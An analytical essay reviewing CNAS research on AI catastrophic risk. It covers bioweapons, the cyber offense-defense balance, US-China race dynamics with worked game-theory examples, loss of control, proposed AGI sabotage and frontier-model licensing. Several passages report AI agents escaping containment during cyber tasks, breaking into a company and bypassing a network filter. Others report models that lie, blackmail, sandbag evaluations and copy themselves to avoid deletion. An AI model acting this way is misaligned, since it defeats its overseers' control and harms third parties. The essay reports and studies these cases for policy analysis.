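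Their policy proposals were fairly modest. They wanted stricter screening of orders by gene-synthesis companies and cloud labs, regular tests of models' biological knowledge, and methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous material. They would consider licenses only for a narrow set of biological design tools, and only if catastrophic capabilities began to appear. Progress has been uneven. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that US screening rules still do not bind every private provider. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, to test biological design tools. It also criticizes the Trump administration for proposing to cut the budgets of CAISI and its parent agency.

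Others expected faster change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to mount a large-scale biological attack. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) still called the present risks low, but expected them to grow as AI became more capable.

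Much of the early evidence came from exercises in which people wrote plans or answered questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do standard laboratory tasks with either AI models or the internet alone. Roughly four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After pooling the data, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

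That interval runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling, so the result is consistent with the word "marginal" but doesn't rule out real help. The trial also tested novices, so it can't show what AI does for a trained biologist. It used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the much stronger ones released since. For biology, the best available test does not contradict the 2024 judgment, but it is already out of date.

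### Will AI favor hackers or defenders?

The judgment has held up less well in cyber operations. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) found that AI had, on balance, helped defenders so far, though it started from the usual view that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must protect everything. AI lets defenders watch huge networks around the clock and respond at machine speed. Defenders can also pool their data, which attackers working in secret often can't.

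Withers then focused mostly on how this could reverse. He said he did so because a reversal would do so much damage, not necessarily because the evidence for it was stronger. Scholars also haven't settled the older question of whether cyberspace favors offense or defense, though they lean toward offense, according to the literature review *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

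His most interesting argument is about the cost of inference, or running a model after its training. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but the best AI models do better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. Suppose that a thorough AI search for weaknesses costs $1,000 per system. A company would have to spend $50 million to search all of its 50,000 systems, while an attacker could pick 50 promising ones for $50,000. Like human experts, AI would then be too expensive for defenders to use everywhere.

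Falling prices weaken this argument. According to Withers, the price of a given level of capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. But the newest models remain expensive, and complex software has so many flaws that a better model will probably keep finding more. Defenders also benefit more from each search when they share the results, because a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. The outcome depends on whether the best attacks need the most expensive models, which Withers left open.

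Withers thought the most destabilizing change would be an AI that could carry out a whole cyberattack, from reconnaissance to damage, without human help. Sophisticated operations take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labor, so a military rarely has one ready when it needs it. He saw this as one reason cyberattacks played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI removed the delay, a state could combine cyberattacks with a military first strike, and the exchange might move too fast for diplomats to calm it down. Attackers would also suffer less than defenders from unreliable AI, particularly if they didn't mind collateral damage.

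In 2025, AI's scores on hacking tests were rising much faster than its practical effects on cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Anthropic's best result rose from 20 percent in February to about 55 percent in May. Yet Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had seen state-backed hackers use AI mainly for research, translation and coding, with no fundamentally new kinds of attack. So far, AI had most clearly helped with writing convincing scam messages. In 2024, the Pentagon's senior information security officer said he had looked for good uses of AI in cybersecurity and was "not seeing too many". Withers called the practical impact largely incremental and AI's ability to carry out complex operations alone nascent.

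A year later, that description no longer fit. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend.

According to *Sovereign Agents*, a later CNAS report, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tasks. In one case OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An expert consultation by the National Academies compares the situation with the late 1990s, when people adopted networked computers faster than they learned to secure them.

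A break-in at one company is still far from a catastrophe as Drexel and Withers defined it. But their statement was about risk, which can rise before anything terrible happens. The 2026 results make it hard to argue that AI does not significantly affect cyber risk.

Differences in how quickly AI is adopted may explain the contrast with other domains. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Its evidence includes a survey of about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, most of which still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Slow adoption is reassuring about faults that arise when a hospital or power company installs AI, but much less so about hackers, who can adopt a new model without approval from the organizations they target.

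### Problems with the taxonomy

The four dimensions are a decent checklist, and the trading example would look less dangerous if any one of them were missing. But the list has 22 entries and no probabilities, so an official with a limited budget can't use it to decide whether to fund interpretability research or operator training. Some entries also fit poorly. Social resilience, for instance, has more to do with how a country recovers from a failure than with how anyone develops AI.

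Other researchers divide the subject differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) separates existing risks that AI makes worse from new ones that it creates, which helps a government decide whether an existing agency can handle a given risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from an initial hazard to the final harm for six risks, including cyber offense and loss of control. Analysts can use these pathways to ask how often each step would follow from the one before and where a safeguard would help most. For events that have never happened, many of the answers would still be guesses.

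The severity scale has a different weakness because it depends on a state's capacity to respond, which nobody can measure very well in advance. Katrina was labeled a catastrophe after the response had failed. The word "mismanaged" makes prediction even harder, because incompetent leaders can turn a moderate shock into a catastrophe, and an official can hardly put that in a forecast. Financial crises also don't fit the lower levels of the scale, since a national market has no county or state government to handle the early stages.

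One practical advantage of defining catastrophe by the response is that a government can lower the risk by responding better, even if it doesn't know which failure is coming. Drexel and Withers wanted federal agencies to study AI in each high-risk domain and to support better testing of models. They also wanted the United States to become more resilient to AI catastrophes that begin abroad, where American testers and regulators have no say.

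## Does competition with China make AI accidents more likely?

CNAS authors who write about AI catastrophes that begin abroad usually focus on China. Paul Scharre thinks the rivalry between the United States and China is itself dangerous because it gives both governments a reason to use systems they haven't finished testing. Bill Drexel thinks China would be an unusually risky place to develop AI even without a race, and that Americans would be safer if the United States had a bigger lead.

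### Believing in a race

Scharre argued in the Foreign Affairs article *Killer Apps* (2019) that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems. A government with a new AI hacking tool, for instance, might cut its testing short because it feared that a rival was about to deploy one too, and this could cause an accident even if the fear was mistaken.

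Two years later, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that a military AI arms race existed. He used the researcher Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition between rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget of more than $700 billion, or roughly 0.7 percent. Even doubling that sum in a year would have added less than one percentage point to the budget's growth.

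Wallace's test doesn't count companies, which do most of the investing in AI. Scharre replied that counting them would only weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race, since most of their money doesn't go into weapons. That's fair, but companies can race too, and the agents that escaped containment in summer 2026 belonged to companies.

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, which then respond. He worried that each side might automate more to keep up, until the fighting moved too fast for people to control. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

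The other danger arises while militaries are still developing their systems. Scharre's example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem called vortex ring state, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. The case shows that skipping tests can have fatal results, but because the deadline was domestic, it isn't evidence that foreign competition leads militaries to skip them.

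A slow bureaucracy can still act hastily. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

### A choice between testing and rushing

Two states could end up racing just because each believes the other will, as an example with invented numbers shows. States A and B have each built a new AI system and must choose between finishing the tests and fielding it now. A state that fields its system alone gains 2 points, and the other loses 4. When a state fields an untested system, accidents also make that state lose an average of 3 points and the other state 1. Each cell in the table gives A's result and then B's.

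| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| A rushes | −1, −5 | −4, −4 |

If A is sure that B will test, A does better by testing too. If A is sure that B will rush, it does better by rushing. Both would prefer to test, but if each expects the other to rush, they both lose 4 points. Let q be the probability that A gives to B rushing. Then A gains by rushing when

q > (c − g) / (L − g)

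where g is the gain from fielding alone (2), L is the loss from being left behind (4) and c is what a state's own accidents cost it (3). The threshold here is one half, so A rushes as soon as it thinks B is more likely than not to do so, even if B has no such plan.

The formula does not include the harm each state's accidents do to the other, because the state that causes that harm does not bear it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long literature on how such spillovers, combined with competition, lead to greater risk-taking. It also quotes the researchers Geist and Lohn, who expected the riskiest period to come immediately after AI makes something new possible. A state that skips its tests fields its system during that period.

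Scharre's remedies change different terms in the formula. Better testing facilities shorten the delay, so a state that tests falls less far behind. If L drops from 4 to 3.2, the threshold rises to 83 percent, and at 3 or below a state never gains by rushing. Telling a rival how you test your systems should lower its q, and visible spending on safety research is more convincing than a promise. Announcing an "AI arms race" raises q, so Scharre wanted officials to stop. None of these remedies works if the prize is so big that g exceeds c, as it might be for artificial general intelligence, because both states then rush whatever they believe.

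Scharre admitted that China and Russia might not cooperate in good faith. He thought better testing at home was the most important step because the United States could take it alone. He told TIME that his concern about accidents was a minority view among national security people, who tend to prioritize staying ahead.

Some businesspeople also have reasons to promote the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message from the technology executive Alexandr Wang to President Trump that read "America Must Win the AI War." In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese global dominance as AI's greatest risk.

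### Why might the accident happen in China?

In the example, both states know how much an accident would harm them. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then a research assistant at CNAS, argued that China tends to forget its disasters. The Communist Party censors news of them, so the public can't demand reform and officials don't have to learn from them. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the government promised reforms and buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley called the result "disaster amnesia" and contrasted it with Ohio, where legislators were working on new rules within months of a toxic train derailment in 2023.

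In terms of the example, Beijing's estimate of c is too low. If it believes that accidents will subtract 1.5 points instead of 3, it gains by rushing whether or not the United States does, so American restraint would accomplish very little.

Drexel and Kelley also thought that countries trying to catch up usually take more risks than the leader. They pointed to Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which an estimated 30 million people starved, and to China's hurry to enter the satellite launch business in the 1990s, when a rocket hit a Chinese town. They also worried about public opinion. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

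The Center also expected Beijing to handle an AI accident badly. The Chinese government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, the government took weeks to acknowledge that people could infect each other, and by then seven million people had left the city.

*Catalyzing Crisis* based its warning about China on the same reasoning. Drexel and Withers considered that warning perhaps the most underappreciated part of the subject.

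### How good is the evidence?

The historical cases are better evidence of how China would respond to an accident than of how likely one is. SARS and COVID-19 are good reasons to expect that a Chinese AI accident would get worse before outsiders heard about it. But a famine caused by farm policy is weak evidence of how engineers test software. Kelley said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that she was concerned about the censorship and loose safety culture behind it.

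Drexel and Kelley's choice of cases also weakens their conclusion that the most acute risks of catastrophe come from authoritarian states. They began with Chernobyl, but CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) points out that one other nuclear accident has reached the top of the international severity scale. That was Fukushima, in democratic Japan. The 2010 flash crash, another of their examples, happened in the United States.

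They conceded that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it pioneers new AI capabilities. That concession looks more important now because the developers that disclosed escapes in summer 2026 were all American-owned. According to Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS, OpenAI's case, disclosed on 21 July, was the first publicly known escape.

Still, counting public accidents can't show which country is safer, because American companies reported theirs, whereas Chinese censors might have stopped a Chinese company from doing the same. The lack of reported accidents in China is consistent with nothing having gone wrong there, but also with Drexel and Kelley being right.

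Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that China does regulate AI, and replied that much of its AI legislation served only to keep companies obedient and competitive. In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026), a senior fellow at CNAS, reported that developers must register public-facing AI products, submit documentation and pass a security assessment before deployment. Generative AI must "reflect socialist core values", and the government's 2025 safety framework includes "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. Remler concluded that the system was an instrument of political control. A compulsory check could still delay a careless launch, but examiners looking for forbidden opinions may not notice that a model can help someone make a pathogen.

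Attitudes in China have changed too. In 2023 Drexel described Chinese writers on AI safety as "somewhat peripheral". A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that views of AI safety in China's AI community had shifted significantly. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote that China's AI safety institute faced substantial challenges at home.

More talk about safety doesn't necessarily produce safer models. Remler reported that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. This finding is better evidence about Chinese AI than any train crash, although it concerns sabotage more than accidents. It matters outside China because Chinese developers let anyone download their models.

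### What would a bigger American lead do?

In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel, now a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, rated the potential for US–China cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", the best score among the four areas he examined. He expected a race to the bottom in AI norms if an uncooperative China nearly caught up with the United States, so he wanted the United States to extend its lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions as far as possible. He also wanted Washington to emphasize AI risks less abroad, because developing countries suspect that safety rules would hold them back and Beijing exploits that suspicion.

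Scharre and Drexel both warn of a race to the bottom, but they disagree about what American restraint would achieve. Scharre values restraint because China can observe it and feel less need to hurry. Drexel thinks it would mostly put the United States at a disadvantage, because he expects China to hurry anyway.

In the example, the case for a lead is fairly clear. A country that is far ahead can finish its tests and still be first, so its L is small. If L is below 3, the United States should test even when it is certain that China will rush. But Americans would still lose a point whenever China has an accident. A bigger American lead could even make those accidents more likely if countries gamble more when they are behind, as Drexel and Kelley argued. Drexel and Withers had written about countries that think they are *slightly* behind, so a country that is hopelessly behind might give up,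 though nobody knows how large a lead that would take.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of using an arms race as a pretext for discarding safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age, and cites Drexel and Kelley on this point. That seems unfair to their article, which urged American companies and the government to do more on safety. The criticism better fits the advice to talk less about risks, though Drexel also recommended continuing safety diplomacy more discreetly.

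Chinese readers may also be suspicious of the argument for an American lead in AI. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center in Beijing, argues that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. An official who believes this is unlikely to be reassured by American claims that US dominance makes AI safer.

Most CNAS authors combine the two positions to some degree. Scharre thought it "undoubtedly true" that China and Russia cared less about safety, and he wanted the United States to keep competing while testing properly. Drexel and Kelley wanted to restrict the flow of easily weaponized research to China, but they also wanted global safety standards and monitoring of advanced AI labs. Drexel told Webster that limits on chip sales would help keep China from getting the most dangerous capabilities. A CNAS commentary of April 2022 called on the United States and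 China to act against AI accidents.

The 2025 commentary on AI's "Chernobyl moment" treats safety as a way to keep the US lead in AI. It cites a statistical association between the Three Mile Island accident and a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide, and warns that an AI disaster could similarly leave the United States behind. Remler distrusts the framing of AI competition as a race because it makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat even if an American system is better.

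The longer safety testing takes, the harder it is to favor both safety and a lead over China, and when a safeguard takes months, someone has to decide which matters more.

### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic faced that choice in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version in February, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

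This is close to what Scharre feared, since a company's caution now depends on how its rivals are doing. It also supports Drexel's view that a leader has more room to be careful. But the rival could as easily be in California as in China, and a bigger American lead over China would not relieve the pressure from a Californian rival.

OpenAI and Anthropic did then pause some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had already paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool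 use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had got past a network filter during training.

Neither company waited for China to agree to a pause, so competition evidently doesn't rule out all restraint. In the example's terms, the incidents probably raised the companies' estimates of c, because they no longer had to imagine what an escaped agent might do. But the companies stopped after the incidents, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. Keeping its best model on hold for months while a rival catches up would be a harder test of a company's restraint.

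## How seriously does CNAS take general AI and loss of control?

In the same 2019 Foreign Affairs article that warned against rushing unsafe AI into service, Paul Scharre wrote that the risks weren't "something out of science fiction" and that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising." He said the real threat would come from humans. Seven years later, he warned militaries that an AI system might secretly work against the people using it.

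By then CNAS authors were also using "loss of control" in a narrower and stranger sense than Danzig's, to mean an AI system acting against its operators' intentions.

### From robot uprising to insider threat

CNAS's view of loss of control changed gradually. In a primer for CNAS (2024), Drexel and Withers listed loss of control as one of 22 issues and set extinction aside as more speculative than other catastrophes. In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers called AI risk management "A Public Problem in Private Hands" in the title of their chapter in the CNAS (2025) preparedness report. On that view, an agent that escapes its developer's control is a problem for the government as well as the company.

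Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, remained a more awkward subject. In December 2025, a CNAS commentary in The Dispatch described proposals ranging from a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI to military preemption to stop anyone from building it. It recommended starting from humility, since "no one knows whether AGI is possible".

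In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (4 March 2026), Scharre warned that AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals against its user or developer, was "a new kind of insider threat". In tests, AI systems had lied to users, tried to blackmail them, tampered with files, and deliberately performed badly on evaluations. Some had tried to secretly copy themselves to avoid deletion. Scharre admitted that this sounded like science fiction.

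Security officials use "insider threat" for a trusted person who misuses legitimate access. Fences and passwords don't stop insiders, so agencies vet their staff, monitor them and limit what any one person can do alone. Monitoring and limits should work reasonably well on AI. Vetting is harder, because a model that deliberately hides its abilities may pass. Scharre wanted new methods for evaluating and monitoring AI systems.

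A system can work against its operators without deceiving anyone. CNAS (2026) warned later that month that improving a misaligned model's capabilities could worsen the results. Suppose engineers want a system to find missile launchers, but it has learned to look for any large truck. The area contains 10 launchers and 90 ordinary trucks. If the system spots 30 percent of what it looks for, it marks 3 launchers and 27 ordinary trucks. An upgrade that raises the rate to 90 percent makes it mark 9 launchers and 81 ordinary trucks. If the system had learned to look for launchers but often missed them, the same upgrade would simply have improved the results.

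In April, a CNAS article in Foreign Policy (2026) made the point about deception more bluntly, saying that language models have "even been demonstrated to lie and scheme against their own users". The demonstrations Scharre cited took place in tests, which researchers often design to give a model a reason to misbehave. The results show that models can scheme, but they're a poor guide to how often models would do so in an ordinary office or command post.

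The escapes of summer 2026 are better evidence that agents will break through limits on their own. But an agent that breaks out while working on an assigned task doesn't necessarily have a secret goal, so the escapes support fears of losing control more than fears of scheming. Scharre's concern was also narrower than the one in public debates about superintelligence. He was writing about whether a military could trust its own systems and didn't claim that scheming would lead to extinction.

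### A world in which AGI exists

Jacob Stokes, the Asia specialist, went further in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), where he examined how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. He assumed for the sake of argument that AGI was imminent or already existed, without predicting whether or when anyone would build it. He then offered what he called "informed speculation" based on the history of the rivalry and of international relations.

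Military planners similarly assume a war to test a plan. The method let Stokes describe what AGI might do to the balance of power while avoiding an argument that nobody can settle. But it also limits what officials can do with his conclusions, because a government needs some idea of how likely AGI is before it can decide how much to spend preparing for it.

He then asked whether China is trying to build AGI at all. He considered four interpretations of the evidence and concluded that the best description was a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it wasn't the guiding ambition of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and Stokes thought it might never be.

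If Chinese developers mostly want useful AI that companies will adopt, the United States could end up racing for AGI against a country with a different goal. American officials who announced an AGI race might then persuade Beijing to join it, which is close to what Scharre feared in 2019.

Stokes proposed five mechanisms through which AGI could make either country more or less powerful:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
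- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Stokes didn't think that building AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to apply it to specific, valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than it could by other means. For instance, an AGI that designs a superb missile adds little to the power of a country whose factories can't build it. Stokes thought that turning AGI into power might sometimes be unworkable, and he discussed limits on each mechanism because the debate "often veers into the fantastical".

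Loss of control is an odd item on this list because the harm would come from the same system that was supposed to make the country stronger. The other mechanisms also increase the damage it could do. A government that has handed its logistics, factories and intelligence analysis to AGI has more to lose if the AGI stops obeying than one that still uses it mainly to draft documents.

Measuring AGI by its effect on the balance of power can also hide how bad an accident would be. An AI disaster that hurt both countries equally wouldn't change the balance, although both would be much worse off. Remler's objection to thinking of AI as a race applies here too.

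Stokes divided the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. He warned that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI turned out to be neither discrete nor observable. That seems quite likely given the definition. A system might match people at 60 percent of office tasks one year and 75 percent the next, and an intelligence agency could not tell from any particular percentage that China had entered a new phase.

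### Talking to China while planning to stop it

Stokes made nine recommendations, some of which work against each other. He wanted the United States to create diplomatic channels with allies and China to discuss AGI. The timing was good because Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. But he also wanted officials to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China got it first.

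Stokes's reason for planning an intervention was that China might achieve a "surprise technological breakthrough" (TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). The country that was behind could then infiltrate the leader's facilities or attack them through computer networks. Stokes thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The final option was missiles and bombs, which he called the most dangerous and the most likely to cause escalation.

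At an online event after the report came out, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how an earlier generation of officials learned how nuclear weapons worked and used the science to work out policy. He thought China's alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing AGI, but noted that it had been decades since US intelligence was organized to collect technological secrets.

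Some of the coverage made Stokes's position sound more extreme than it was. Wilkins and TechRadar both reported that he treated AGI as inevitable, though he had expressly avoided doing so. Wilkins wrote that a country behind in the race "could" try sabotage, and TechRadar, quoting the same sentence, presented this as advice that the United States "should" do so. Stokes recommended an exercise, which doesn't commit anyone to an attack and might even convince officials that one wouldn't work, for instance because China would keep copies of the model in places they couldn't find.

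Still, there is a good case that such planning is itself destabilizing. If Chinese leaders think the United States might strike when they are about to reach AGI, they have a reason to get through that phase quickly and in secret. They could spread their computing across more sites or move it underground, and skip safety tests that might give an enemy time to act. Secrecy would also undermine another of Stokes's recommendations, that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

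China could apply the same reasoning to the United States. TechRadar asked whether Beijing would be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself, which is a fair question given that American developers are ahead. Such an attack is plausible, since Iran has already hit Amazon data centers with missiles.

TechRadar also asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China is on the cusp. American intelligence would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if that were true, and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The probability that a given alarm is correct is then

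(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

so about seven alarms in ten would be false. The figures are only illustrative, but rare events generally produce this problem, and here a false alarm could start a war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

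Stokes's skepticism about AGI also weakens the argument for strikes. A preventive war could make sense only if coming second were irreversible. If AGI doesn't automatically bring dominance, the United States would still have time after a Chinese breakthrough to respond in less dangerous ways, such as catching up.

The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times responded with *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that CNAS's founders included Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official. It also treated Stokes's remark about reasoning from science to policy as an admission that he was trying to influence policy. Stokes was speaking for himself, as CNAS authors do, but a Chinese official who has watched CNAS staff move into government has little reason to rely on that distinction.

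### Would a threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticizes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for its "relentless danger of preemptive action". Under the proposal, rivals would answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Its supporters think this threat could be stabilizing because no state would gain by trying, and they hope the sabotage would also stop a project that was about to lose control of its system.

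The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the timing differs. A nuclear power with survivable weapons can safely wait, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, so doubtful intelligence gives it a reason to act sooner.

The game models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* support the same conclusion. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual sabotage. To use invented numbers, each country might get 3 points if both leave each other's AGI projects alone and 1 point if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage is then worth an extra point whatever the other country does. This situation is worse than the race over testing, in which a state that trusted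 its rival to be careful did best by being careful too.

RAND found that competition became still more intense with the addition of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes. But in the last version of the model, shared dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. To see why, suppose that each country's sabotage raises the chance of a loss of control by r, because the victim hides its work and hurries, and that such a disaster would cost each country D points. A country now does better to leave its rival alone when

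rD > 1

If a disaster would mean losing 50 points, a 2 percent increase in its probability cancels the gain from sabotage, and any larger increase makes restraint the better choice. But each government acts on its own estimate. If Washington puts the increase at 3 percent and Beijing at 1 percent, only Washington holds back. Diplomats could therefore help by exchanging evidence about AI accidents, so that neither government badly underestimates the risk.

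Stokes knew that his proposals conflicted. He expected rivalry and the need for coordination to exist "in a state of constant tension", and wanted policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing between the two. He and Remler had also urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, in a commentary that CNAS republished alongside the AGI report. But talks about loss of control require each side to reveal something about its accidents and its most advanced systems, which an attacker would also want to know.

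### Should smaller accidents come first?

*To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller* (2023), a CNAS commentary in The Messenger, accepts that AI poses long-term and far-reaching threats. But it complains that policymakers were concentrating on AGI and other theoretical risks at the expense of harms that existing systems were already causing.

Its leading example is MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering drugs. Researchers showed in early 2022 that it could design thousands of novel chemical weapons within hours. MegaSyn was a specialized program, so a law that covered only the most capable general-purpose models would have missed it, even if the law worked perfectly on the models it did cover.

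The example is less convincing as a case of present harm. MegaSyn produced designs on a computer, and somebody would still have had to make the chemicals and use them. The danger was nearer than that of AGI, but it had not yet hurt anyone. Present harms are not clearly separate from theoretical ones, and officials who worked only on present harms would have ignored MegaSyn too.

The events of 2026 made it even harder to separate ordinary incidents from theoretical risks. When The Messenger ran the commentary, an AI agent escaping its developer's control was still a theoretical risk. Investigators now have actual escapes to study, with logs, victims and specific safeguards that failed. Someone who thinks ordinary incidents should come first would give those escapes high priority, well above an exercise about Chinese AGI.

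## How would CNAS regulate frontier models?

A law on dangerous AI models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before they are built. CNAS authors have mostly relied on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Before training starts, a developer knows how much compute it plans to use, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

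They agreed less about what the duty should be. Some wanted developers to obtain a license, while others discussed only thresholds or reporting.

### Who proposed licensing?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that he supported licensing. CNAS (2023) published its researchers' reactions the next day. Josh Wallin thought Altman's position was consistent with other expert assessments, but asked what metrics would determine whether a company needed a license. Michael Depp expected much more acrimony over the details than at the hearing. Caleb Withers told skeptics to "call his bluff" and regulate the most advanced models, which he said would burden only a handful of rich companies. None of the researchers worked out a licensing scheme. *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now* (2023), a CNAS commentary published in The Hill the following month, argued that light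 regulation would not stop frontier AI from becoming concentrated in a few companies.

The licensing proposal is in Fist, Depp and Withers (2023), *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, filed on 20 July 2023 with OSTP, the White House science office. They asked Congress to create a frontier AI regulator to license the deployment of frontier models. Ideally, the regulator would also license training, because "deployment" is hard to define and someone might steal or leak a model before its release. In the simplest version, a developer would need a license before starting any training run above a set amount of compute.

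The three authors defined frontier models as leading general-purpose models that could plausibly do serious damage to the public or to national security. They were mainly worried about weapons research, hacking and deception. To cover the next generation of models, they suggested a threshold of around 10²⁷ "bit operations", which would have cost about $100 million. Bit operations are the number of operations multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three times the compute used for GPT-4.

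To get a license, a developer would have to meet safety standards, which could include thorough risk assessments and external evaluations. Fist and colleagues wanted evaluators to deliberately look for harmful behavior, fine-tune the model to bring out latent capabilities, and allow for the possibility that it was trying to deceive them. Some details of the tests would stay secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass. Outside evaluators would not sell the developer other services or receive pay that depended on the result. The filing says who would need a license but leaves future standards to define which results would lead the regulator to refuse one.

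An article in Lawfare argues that licensing may be an effective way to regulate frontier models, since liability applies only after someone has suffered harm. But it warns that loopholes or a technically incompetent agency could leave critical gaps. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation, although the government could achieve some of the same goals under existing laws.

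### What counts as a frontier model?

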